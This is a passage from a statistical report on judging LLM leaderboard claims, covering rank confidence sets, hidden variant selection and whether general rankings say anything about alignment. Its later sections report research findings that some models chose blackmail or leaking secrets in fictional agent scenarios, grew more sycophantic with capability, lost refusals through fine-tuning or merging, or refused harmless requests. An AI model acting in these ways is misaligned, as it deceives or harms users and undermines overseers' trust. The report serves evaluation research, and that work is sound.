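A test of a single pair of models is valid if the reader chose the pair before seeing the ranking, but not if the reader picked it from the ranking. In the earlier example of ten equally good models, the top and bottom scores differ by 2.2 standard errors of the difference on average, so an ordinary test of that pair would usually give a false positive.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) accounts for shared questions, subject groups and multiple comparisons in one statistical model. Its analysis of six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions shows that claiming one model is better than another requires both pairing their answers to each question and correcting for multiple comparisons.

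Rank confidence sets go further and give the range of true ranks that the data allow. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed the version described by Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, which also provides free software. For one model, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the model's lead or deficit against every other model, and divide each by its standard error.
2. Simulate the errors in all these differences together, keeping their correlations, and record the largest in each simulation. The value that it exceeds only 5% of the time becomes the threshold.
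3. Count the rivals that are better by more than the threshold, and those that are worse by more than the threshold.
4. The best possible rank is one more than the number of better rivals. The worst is the total number of models minus the number of worse ones.

On a leaderboard of 100 models, a model that is clearly worse than 3 others and clearly better than 80 has a true rank between 4 and 20. Ties are not a problem here because the simulation covers errors in score differences rather than the ranks themselves.

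This set is *marginal*: it has a 95% chance of containing the true rank of one model chosen in advance. A *simultaneous* set has a 95% chance of containing the true ranks of all models at once, and its threshold must cover every pair of models. For ten models with equal, independent errors, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors for a single pair to about 2.7 for a marginal set and 3.2 for a simultaneous one. A reader who is interested in a model because it ranks first needs the simultaneous set.

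The method also works for votes. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) applied it to about 55,000 Arena comparisons, letting the ratings of five older models vary with prompt length. The order changed with length, and for long prompts several of the models could no longer be distinguished. The researchers also explain that checking whether two models' score intervals overlap is not a valid way to rank them, because a rank depends on differences between models, and separate intervals ignore how the errors are correlated.

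### Which models could be the best

Showing that a model is first doesn't require estimating every model's rank. An older statistical method, multiple comparisons with the best, identifies only the models that could truly be first. It excludes any model that a rival beats by more than a threshold, which is set so that the truly best model has at least a 95% chance of remaining. If only one model remains, the data support ranking it first. With ten models and equal, independent errors, the threshold is about 2.4 standard errors, lower than for either kind of rank set.

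*The Leaderboard Lottery* applies the method to data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Depending on the task, the reported winner was truly the best in 0% to 58% of resamples. The 95% sets of possible winners contained 8 to 35 models, so ranking first on such a task means little more than being one of that many candidates for first place. These results are for single tasks. An average of six tests has less noise, so its set could be smaller.

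The csranks software can produce a similar set for any cut-off. When a developer claims a top-ten place, the appropriate check is the set of all models that could be among the top ten.

### Predicting the rank on a new test

All the methods so far concern the true ranking on tests like those already used. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ask where a model would rank on a new test. They calculate a marginal rank interval for the model on each existing test. They then sort the lower and upper ends of these intervals separately, and take a low value from the list of lower ends and a high value from the list of upper ends.

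They demonstrated this on TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 datasets. Each model's interval ran from the 13th smallest of its 51 lower ends to the 39th smallest of its upper ends. Their settings guarantee only a 45% chance that this interval contains the model's rank on a new dataset. A stronger guarantee would require wider intervals.

The Open LLM Leaderboard has six tests, which is too few for a strong guarantee about a new one. If each test's interval has 95% coverage, the method can guarantee at most about 66% coverage for a seventh test, using an interval that runs from the lowest of the six lower ends to the highest of the six upper ends. The new test must also come from the same population as the others, so six tests of knowledge and reasoning give no guarantee about a test of honesty.

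In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, ordinary bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks in only 66% of cases when models were tied, compared with 98% for their own intervals on single tests.

The next table sets out what each method answers, assuming the usual 95% level for the confidence sets.

| Method | Question it answers | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| RULER's correction | How much too high is the score at this rank? | The average bias over repeated tests |
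| RULER's intervals and tiers | Which ranks does a model take when the items change? | No fixed error rate; by default they keep 80% of resampled ranks |
| Marginal rank set | What is the true rank of a model chosen in advance? | At most a 5% chance of missing it |
| Simultaneous rank sets | What are the true ranks of all the models? | At most a 5% chance of missing any of them |
| Multiple comparisons with the best | Which models could truly be first? | At most a 5% chance of excluding the best |
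| Hierarchical rank interval | Where would a model rank on a new test of the same kind? | The chance of missing that rank, at a level the user sets |

Multiple comparisons with the best is the closest fit for a claim that one model is the best on a leaderboard. RULER is more useful for quoting the winning score.

### Scores reached by tuning on the test items

RULER assumes that each model was finished before anyone ran the test. If a developer used the test items to search for a better prompt or program, the table shows only the result of the search. For this case, Zhang and colleagues proposed SIREN, a method that uses a frozen shortlist and repeated splits. It requires items that the search never used.

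In each split, SIREN gives more weight to candidates that score higher on the selection items, then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the evaluation items. It averages the results over many splits and computes a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items.

In SIREN's main experiments, each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. A candidate at 60% gets only 5% more weight than one at 55%, so SIREN's estimate is close to the plain average of the shortlist. It is a fair estimate of how this shortlist and weighting rule perform on new items, but it can be too low for the single best candidate. SIREN's guarantees also treat the finished search as fixed, so they don't cover what another run would find.

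The project's code page, *SIREN* (jznmsl, 2026), reports tests with 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using two search methods and four budgets. The winning candidate's score was too high in all 176 combinations, by 1.0 to 1.9 pp on average in the four groups of results. SIREN's average error was between −0.2 and +0.1 pp. The page measures both errors against the quantity that SIREN estimates, so part of the winner's excess may be a real advantage over the rest of the shortlist.

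Outsiders can rarely run SIREN because they lack the shortlist and its item-level results, but they can ask the developer to report such an estimate. If the search used every available item, the developer has to write or collect new items.

### How many items a leaderboard needs

When the leading models are tied, the winner's inflation is proportional to the standard error, so halving it also takes about four times as many items. Xu and colleagues used their correction for SWE-bench Verified to turn this into a planning rule, with the target inflation in percentage points:

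items needed = (25.1 / target)²

The top score is inflated by an average of 1 percentage point on a test of about 630 items, 0.5 points on about 2,500, and 0.25 points on about 10,000. These figures assume that the mix of models and items stays the same. If the leading models differ slightly in true score, a longer test starts to separate them, and the inflation falls faster than these figures show.

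A test can be long enough to make the top score accurate but still far too short to determine which model is first. With 2,500 items, the top score would be inflated by half a point on average. But detecting a half-point lead between two models that differ on 10% of items requires about 31,000 items by the earlier formula.

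## Testing a lead when the number of private variants is unknown

RULER and the rank methods correct for the models in the published table, but not for variants that a developer privately tested and discarded. An outsider doesn't know how many of those variants there were or how strongly their errors are correlated, so no single correction fits every case.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, start from the published lead and calculate how many variants the developer could have tested before luck became a plausible explanation. The answer depends on the within-family correlation, which the reader has to assume, so the result is a *sensitivity curve* that gives a maximum number of variants for each assumed correlation. The idea resembles Rosenthal's "file drawer" calculation of 1979, which gives the number of unpublished null results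 that would overturn a published finding.

*Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) models the behaviour of researchers who repeat an analysis until it succeeds, and derives one stricter threshold for significance. For medical research, according to Yang and Chen, this is roughly the ordinary threshold for a 1% test instead of a 5% test. However, a model of researchers' behaviour can't supply the within-family correlation, because that is a property of the variants.

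### The worst case

Suppose a developer tests k variants and releases the one with the highest score. The null hypothesis is that none of the k is truly better than the rival. Under this hypothesis, luck is most likely to produce a large lead when every variant is exactly as good as the rival, because a worse variant is less likely to come out ahead. A lead too large for luck to explain in that case is therefore also too large when some variants are worse.

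Yang and Chen treat the scores as normally distributed with equal standard errors. Let r be the within-family correlation and q the correlation between the errors of a variant and the rival. Since all the models answer the same items, q is usually well above zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide each variant's lead over the rival by the standard error of that lead. In the worst case, each result follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
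2. Find the correlation R between the leads of two variants. It is positive even if all the scores are independent, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score:

R = 1 − (1 − r) / (2(1 − q))

3. Split each lead into a part H that all the variants share and a part of its own, with weights √R and √(1 − R). If H equals h, one variant's lead stays below z with probability Φ((z − √R·h)/√(1 − R)). All k leads stay below z with that probability raised to the power k.
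4. Average over the possible values of h:

P(largest lead > z) = 1 − ∫ φ(h) · Φ((z − √R·h)/√(1 − R))^k dh

The sensitivity curve shows the largest k for which this probability is at most 5%. The test is one-sided, so a model with no hidden variants needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors.

A lead that passes shows that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, though not necessarily the released one. With the same threshold, a developer has at most a 5% chance of releasing a model that passes without being truly better. Both guarantees assume that the standard error is known.

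Some variants are more alike than others, so the formula is safe only if r is the lowest correlation between any two of them. A family of near-copies with one very different member has a high average correlation, but that member still gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score. In a public family of eight Llama 2 fine-tunes, using the average correlation understated how often luck produces a large lead on TruthfulQA, while using the lowest correlation caused no clear failure.

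Yang and Chen checked the formula on 12 public families by setting all the models equal and repeating the selection 100,000 times on resampled items. Large leads were never more common than the formula predicted. In 18 further checks with models they had trained, the formula clearly failed once, when the variants' scores had a different standard error from the rival's. The failure was small, with leads above 1.5 standard errors occurring 18.9% of the time instead of the predicted 18.5%.

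### How many independent variants 27 amount to

The Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment for many attempts, divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. For 27 variants, each lead must be significant at 0.05/27 = 0.19%, which requires a lead of 2.90 standard errors. The correction is valid however correlated the variants' scores are, but it is stricter than necessary when variants are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

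The next table shows the lead required when q is 0.5, close to the average Yang and Chen measured between developers. They use 27 variants as a reference because Singh and colleagues counted that many from Meta on Chatbot Arena. The last column gives the number of independent attempts that would require the same lead.

| Lowest within-family correlation | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent independent variants |
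|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| Any (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

The 27 variants therefore count as 5 to 19 independent ones. Identical variants would count as one.

These numbers apply to testing a lead, not to estimating average inflation. By the earlier formula for expected inflation, 27 variants with a correlation of 0.71 raise the top score only about as much as four independent ones, because the errors they share average out to zero. A significance test must also account for cases where the shared error favours the whole family.

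### The correlation has to match the ranked score

If a leaderboard ranks models by the average of several tests, pooling all the items and comparing which ones two variants each get right usually gives the wrong correlation between them.

Yang and Chen show this with five fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B, tested on 14,042 MMLU items and 1,319 GSM8K items. The pooled correlation is 0.90, but the correlation between errors in the average score is 0.46. In an average that gives each of G tests equal weight, one test contributes

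variance of one item / (G² × number of items)

to the variance of the average. GSM8K has only 8.6% of the items but supplies about 91% of this variance, because a short test has a larger standard error. The fine-tunes' correlation is 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these by each test's share of the variance gives 0.09 × 0.94 + 0.91 × 0.40 = 0.45, close to the measured value.

Pooling hides this because MMLU makes up most of the items. It also makes models look more similar when the tests differ in difficulty. If every variant does better on MMLU than on GSM8K, the pooled correlation rises whether or not their errors are correlated within each test.

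Fine-tuning had also made these small models much worse at GSM8K, so badly formatted answers might have caused the low correlation. Yang and Chen checked this in a larger group that included five more fine-tunes of the same base. The models still gave readable answers to at least 80% of the problems, and pairs with similar accuracy had a correlation of only 0.44 on the average score, so the variants did solve different problems.

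The relevant correlation is different if the reader wants to generalise to new subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, the five fine-tunes' correlation on the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Whole subjects vary more than single items, so MMLU then accounted for most of the variance. Anyone quoting a within-family correlation therefore has to state which score it refers to and whether items or subjects are treated as randomly sampled.

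### Measured within-family correlations

Yang and Chen measured correlations in public families and trained 80 variants of their own. The table uses the average score, with single items resampled, and leaves out the ten fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B described above.

| Variants | Tests averaged | Median correlation | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 public families, 3 to 8 models each | Six tests of version 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
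| 20 fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU and GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 20 fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | MMLU and GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 20 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU and GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 10 preference-trained variants of Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU and GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The median of the public families' averages is 0.71, which supports the value of 0.7 in the earlier examples of expected inflation. That value is too high for testing a lead, because the test depends on the minimum. In a wider survey of 45 public families on MMLU-Pro, 17 had at least one pair below 0.56.

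How much the errors changed depended more on the type of training than on the base model. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, changed the errors much less than ordinary fine-tuning did. A developer whose variants differ only in preference training may therefore gain less from trying many of them on a fixed test.

None of these figures sets a lower limit for a private family. Larger families contain more pairs, so their minimum tends to be lower. Yang and Chen also had no data from leading companies' private variants.

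On Arena the correlation is close to zero, as one would expect if each model collects its own votes. Yang and Chen fitted ratings to 135,632 public votes and found correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same developer. A correlation measured on a fixed test should therefore not be used to excuse private testing on Arena.

### The audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied the test to 395 models from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their results on 28,659 items. They compared each entry with its neighbour from another developer, which gave 394 leads.

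Three of the 394 leads exceeded 1.64 standard errors, so the other 391 were not statistically significant even if the developer had tested just one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% of leads were below 0.78. With 27 hidden variants, one lead remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. None passed the sensitivity test at a correlation of 0.56.

Models far apart on the leaderboard can still differ clearly, so the ranking as a whole isn't random. Neighbours have very similar scores because the leaderboard is crowded. Kotawala found only 11 of 40 pairs unresolved on the same leaderboard, but compared every pair among five models on four individual tests. The size of the gap explains most of the difference. All seven of Kotawala's pairs within 2 pp were unresolved, and all 23 pairs more than 5 pp apart were resolved. The 394 leads are also not independent evidence,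 since most models appear in two comparisons.

For most claims that one entry beats the next, then, counting hidden variants is unnecessary because the lead has already failed. The count matters for the few leads that pass an ordinary test:

| Lead | Size in standard errors | Correlation with rival | Bonferroni, 27 variants | Sensitivity test at 0.56, 27 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first place | 2.61 | 0.57 | Fails | Fails |
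| Version 1, second place | 3.26 | 0.87 | Passes | Does not apply |
| Version 1, third place | 1.81 | 0.50 | Fails | Fails |
| Version 2, first place | 2.44 | 0.75 | Fails | Fails |
| Version 2, fourth place | 3.01 | 0.43 | Passes | Passes |

The sensitivity test doesn't apply to the second-place model on version 1 because that model is too similar to its rival. The formula requires r to be at least 2q − 1, which is 0.75 here, but the assumed r is 0.56. Bonferroni has no such requirement and supports the lead.

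A Bonferroni correction is often enough to test the lead. Dividing 0.05 by the one-sided p-value (the chance that a single equally good model would lead by this much) gives the number of variants that could have been tested with the lead still significant at the 5% level, however correlated their scores are. This is 2 variants for a lead of 2 standard errors, 8 for 2.5 and 37 for 3. The sensitivity curve is most useful for leads between about 2 and 3 standard errors, where the result may depend on how alike the variants were.

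### Reading the curve for the version 1 leader

The top entry on version 1 led its rival by about 1.05 pp, or 2.61 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.0045. After a Bonferroni correction, the lead is still significant at the 0.05 level if there were at most 0.05/0.0045 ≈ 11 private variants. On the sensitivity curve, this limit is higher if the variants were sufficiently alike.

| Lowest within-family correlation | Variants allowed, simple version | Variants allowed, cautious version |
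|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The simple version treats the standard error of the lead and the correlation with the rival as exact. Both are estimates from the winner's own results, and choosing the winner may have distorted them too. The cautious version allows for this by using an upper limit for each. The Bonferroni figure of 11 is also calculated as if the standard error were exact, so it is comparable only with the simple version.

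If the correlation between variants is 0.56, the lead survives 17 variants in the simple version of the test but not 27. Surviving 27 requires a correlation of at least 0.69 between every pair of variants in the simple version and 0.85 in the cautious one. Five of the 12 public families clearly exceed 0.69, but none reaches 0.85. Resampling MMLU by subject raises the simple version's requirement from 0.69 to 0.86.

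The lead is therefore fairly good evidence if the developer chose among seven or fewer variants that it had fixed in advance. If there were 20 or more, the lead is convincing only if the variants were unusually similar. The curve does not show how many variants there were.

### Variants built from feedback

The method's most serious limit is that it covers only a family of variants the developer chose before seeing any scores on the test. The developer may select among them in any way, including by an internal test. But if the developer uses leaderboard scores to decide what to build next, later variants benefit from the luck of earlier ones, and the worst case in the formula no longer holds.

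In the earlier hobbyist example, ten rounds of ten variants added 3.6 standard errors of luck on average, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100 independent variants. Entering k = 100 in the formula would therefore underestimate the luck, even with the correlation set to zero, and a Bonferroni correction for 100 variants would too.

This limit is serious for the Open LLM Leaderboard because many of its merges combined models that already scored highly there. Yang and Chen treat all their verdicts as conditional on the audited families having been fixed in advance, and they found no public record showing that any was. A failed test is still informative, since feedback can only make luck a better explanation for the lead. A pass is much weaker evidence when the model has a long history of merging.

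The audit also treats each pair of models as fixed, so it doesn't correct for a reader who searches the table for an impressive lead. Contamination and training on the test task can produce a lead that easily passes the audit, which tests only whether luck could explain the lead.

Leaderboards that use a language model as judge have another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much a developer gains by reporting the best of 27 variants on Arena data. With human votes, the gain was 45 rating points in a small sample and a projected 10 points at 3,464 votes per model. With one judge and one prompt wording, the projected gain at that sample size was 41 points, because more comparisons don't remove the quirks of a single judge. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced it to 7 points.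 An error bar that reflects only the number of items or votes can make such a lead look much more reliable than it is.

### What a leaderboard would have to disclose

A published count of variants would replace the most important guess in this test. It would be especially useful alongside the limit of three private variants that Singh and colleagues suggested. The Bonferroni correction would then require a lead of only 2.13 standard errors, whatever the correlation, and the version 1 leader would pass.

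But a count is not enough if the developer built variants from feedback. Yang and Chen recommend that operators also ask for a record of how the developer fixed the set of candidates before seeing any results. An operator that has every candidate's item-level results doesn't need the sensitivity curve, because it can calculate the correlations directly and test the candidates together. Testing the chosen model on fresh items would also make the curve unnecessary, and it works even for variants built from feedback, provided that nobody used those items during development.

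Some leaderboard operators can count private variants more easily than others. Arena gives each anonymous model its own label, so it could count a developer's private tests from its own records, but its policy of 30 April 2026 doesn't require anyone to publish that number. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, developers could run the public tests on their own computers, so Hugging Face would have had to rely on what they reported.

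The public submission history is a poor substitute for the number of private variants because it leaves out private tests and mixes unrelated models. Yang and Chen counted 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and 3.2% of the organisations had submitted at least 27. Submitters named a base model for only 16.2% of submissions, so Yang and Chen could not reliably sort the public submissions into families.

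## What a general ranking says about alignment

Suppose the developer of a top-ranked model didn't pick it from many variants because of a lucky score or tune it to the test, and its lead is larger than chance would produce. The ranking then reflects a real difference in ability or in users' preferences. Anyone who cites it as evidence of alignment is using ability or preference as a proxy, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the proxy correlates with alignment across models.

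### How much of a lead carries over

Express each model's ranked score P and its alignment A in standard deviations above or below the average model. Let r be the correlation between P and A (not the within-family correlation of earlier sections). Alignment then splits into a part that the ranked score predicts and a remainder:

A = r × P + √(1 − r²) × remainder

The remainder has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with P. The two weights give A a variance of r² + (1 − r²) = 1, as they should. If P and A jointly follow the normal distribution, the remainder averages zero at every value of P. For a model whose ranked score is z standard deviations above the mean, therefore,

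expected alignment = r × z

With r = 0.5, a model two standard deviations above average on the leaderboard has an expected alignment one standard deviation above average. Its actual alignment varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.87.

The next table applies this to the top-ranked of 100 models, which on average scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The runner-up scores about 0.36 standard deviations lower.

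| Correlation r | Leader's expected alignment | Chance that it is above average | Chance that it beats the runner-up | Chance that it is the best of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.25 | 60% | 51% | 2% |
| 0.3 | +0.75 | 78% | 53% | 5% |
| 0.6 | +1.50 | 97% | 58% | 15% |

Even when a proxy's correlation with alignment is 0.6, the top model on the proxy is the best aligned of 100 only about one time in seven. To come first, a model usually has to score very well on things the proxy measures that are unrelated to alignment. Meanwhile, one of the other 99 models is probably much better aligned than its proxy score would suggest. The best-aligned model is about 2.5 standard deviations above average in alignment, one standard deviation higher than expected for the leaderboard's winner.

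A high rank can therefore be good evidence that a model is better aligned than average. But most alignment claims say that a model is better aligned than its closest rival, and a high rank can be almost no evidence for that.

### How closely safety tests track ability

Nobody has a single measure of alignment, so researchers estimate r with safety tests as stand-ins. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for many tests at once. Their title refers to presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They proceeded in three steps:

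1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests and rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. This sum is a model's capability score, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They oriented every safety test so that higher means safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

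Five of the six tests in version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard are among the 12, so a high version 1 average was nearly the same as a high capability score.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | A language model grades its chat answers highly | 0.79 |
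| Chatbot Arena | Users vote for its answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists prompts built to defeat its refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

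The correlation with capability is positive for some tests in the table and negative for others. In 2024 a capable model was likely to do well at recognising moral norms, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. By the formula above, a model two standard deviations above average in capability had an expected sycophancy score 1.3 standard deviations below average, where a lower score means more sycophancy. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure ability, while tests of what a model tends to do may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found from the same data that the tests that don't correlate with ability mostly don't correlate with each other either, apart from the jailbreak tests.

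Ren and colleagues judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with 0.68, the average correlation between the ability tests. That standard is too lenient, because a combined score contains less noise than a single test and so correlates more strongly with other measures. If the capability score accounts for 71% of the variation in the ability tests, a typical ability test correlates with it at about √0.71 = 0.84. TruthfulQA and ETHICS come close to that, so they behaved much like ordinary ability tests. Chatbot Arena's correlation is 0.62, so more of its variation could come from something other than ability. With 26 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

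The figures also come from models of very different ability, from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. Correlations shrink when the models are more alike. If the ranked scores in a group are only u times as spread out as in the full set, and the relationship is otherwise unchanged, the correlation within the group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.62 across all models falls to 0.16 among top models whose scores have a fifth of the full spread. The smaller correlation is the relevant one for comparing two leading models.

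### What newer models show

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated the exercise on newer models that act as agents. They measured ability as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. Their safety measures included how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how safely it responded to 50 forbidden requests wrapped in three known jailbreak templates. They first tested about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, then added more.

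| Outcome | Correlation with ability, first models | After adding more models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Safety under jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Ability predicted whether a model would finish its task, but did not consistently predict whether it would behave safely. Neither change between the columns is statistically clear, so the data don't show that the relationship has improved in newer models. The changes do illustrate how much a conclusion can depend on which models are in the sample. Behaviour also varied widely between models. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

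How closely a safety score tracks ability also depends on the formula. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe records. Ren and colleagues found the same for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same test, one standard formula correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and another at 0.20. Anyone claiming that "safety" does or doesn't track ability therefore needs to name the metric.

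The ability ranking is unstable. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed only the format and scoring of MMLU's questions, for example by replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols. Models moved by up to eight places in a group of 11. A correlation measured with one setup may not hold for a leaderboard that uses another.

### When ability and safety share a cause

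A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with ability. A model can't tell the truth about a subject it doesn't know, and it can't do what a user intends if it misunderstands the request. Ren and colleagues accept that more ability improves such behaviour. If a test captures a real safety property and tracks ability closely, they expect the property to improve as models become more capable. They object when developers present that improvement as the result of safety work.

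The shared cause therefore helps some alignment claims but not others. A user who wants fewer factual mistakes can reasonably prefer the more capable model. But if a developer is said to have done something special to align its model, the fair comparison is with models of similar ability, and the general ranking adds no evidence.

Developers can also create the correlation. A company with the money to train a strong model can usually afford safety training too, so ability and safety rise together without either causing the other. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the developer matters. Within single organisations, the correlation between ability and safety averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. After they adjusted for ability, differences between organisations still accounted for about a third of the variation in blackmail and leaks and more than half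 of the variation in jailbreaks. These figures are rough because each organisation contributed only a few models.

This link is weakest for the entries that filled the Open LLM Leaderboard. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a company's model can raise its general score without repeating the company's safety training, and may undo some of that training.

### TruthfulQA, the one truthfulness test in the average

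Five of the six tests in the version 1 average measured knowledge, reasoning or language. The sixth, TruthfulQA, seemed to connect the average with alignment because its 817 questions were written to get models to repeat common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues used the version in which the model picks the one true answer from a list.

TruthfulQA measures whether a model's answers match the facts, but researchers usually define honesty as a match between what a model says and what it believes. TruthfulQA gives a model no reason to deceive, so a model can avoid every misconception in the test and still deceive a user when it has a reason to.

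The correlation of 0.81 with capability suggests that TruthfulQA mostly measured knowledge. The correlation was still 0.70 among base models, which only continue text and so might be expected to repeat popular errors regardless of their knowledge.

Fine-tuning could raise the TruthfulQA score in other ways. Chat models gained more per point of capability than base models did, so chat training itself may help. However, Ren and colleagues built the two capability scales separately, so the gains may not be directly comparable. TruthfulQA prompts also leaked into two fine-tuning datasets, and later merged models inherited the effect. Datasets of this kind pair a better answer with a worse one, so a model could learn which answer to prefer on the test questions themselves.

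The average weights six tests equally, so a small lead can come from TruthfulQA alone. An extra 6.3 points on TruthfulQA would be enough to produce the 1.05 percentage point lead of version 1's top entry.

Version 2 dropped TruthfulQA, so a high rank there contains no direct evidence about truthfulness at all.

### What fine-tuning and merging do to refusals

Neither version of the leaderboard tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. A fine-tune could lose much of that behaviour without losing a place.

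Earlier research explains why refusals are fragile. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) summarises it as showing that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety even when the new data are harmless. Refusal often depends on the first few words of the answer, so a small change to how answers begin can remove it. Refusal also corresponds to roughly a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing and generating text. Training that shifts the model along this direction changes its refusals but may leave its knowledge unchanged.

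*SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K gave harmful answers to 27.8% of the requests in one set and 16.4% in another. Merging selected layers to restore safety reduced these rates to 7.5% and 5.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed close to the best of all the methods compared. A leaderboard that scored only GSM8K would have placed the two models close together.

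Fine-tunes of the same base model can also match on general ability but differ widely in how much they help with harmful requests. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant, with instructions that didn't mention safety. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant each fine-tune closed on 12 ability tests. The models trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash each closed a median of 41%. On StrongREJECT, where a higher score means more useful help with harmful requests, the first scored 12.2 and the second 43.6.

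Merging can damage safety or repair it. Combining a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the merged model, according to earlier work cited in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026). But the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use merging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. So readers can't infer from the label "merge" whether merging made an entry more or less safe.

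The simplest case is a merge of a chat model with its own base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested the full range of mixtures for two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the base model's level of 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, stayed nearly flat, between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper presents this as reassuring because merging released no hidden dangerous knowledge. But the models' behaviour did change, and a general leaderboard could miss that because it mostly measures knowledge.

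Merging can also preserve a model's refusals at the expense of its other abilities. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* combined a model trained to classify with one trained to refuse everything. All the merged models kept refusing but lost most of their ability to classify. Fine-tuning for refusal had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as fine-tuning for classification, so the refusal changes dominated the sum. A test that counts only refusals would give such a merge a high safety score.

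*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) therefore argues for measuring safety and capability together. Huang and colleagues' results support this. Their untrained base model refused only 61% of harmful requests but scored a fairly low 16.9 on StrongREJECT, because its other answers were rarely useful. The fine-tune with the lowest risk score on FORTRESS, a test with both dangerous and harmless requests, also refused 22.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's assistant.

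### Length and style in users' votes

A leaderboard based on votes comes closer to measuring what people want, but voters respond to length as well as substance. In the human comparisons run by Huang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when the two answers were of similar length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

*Style control* is the usual correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it there. The method adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

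log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × style difference

For length, the style difference starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

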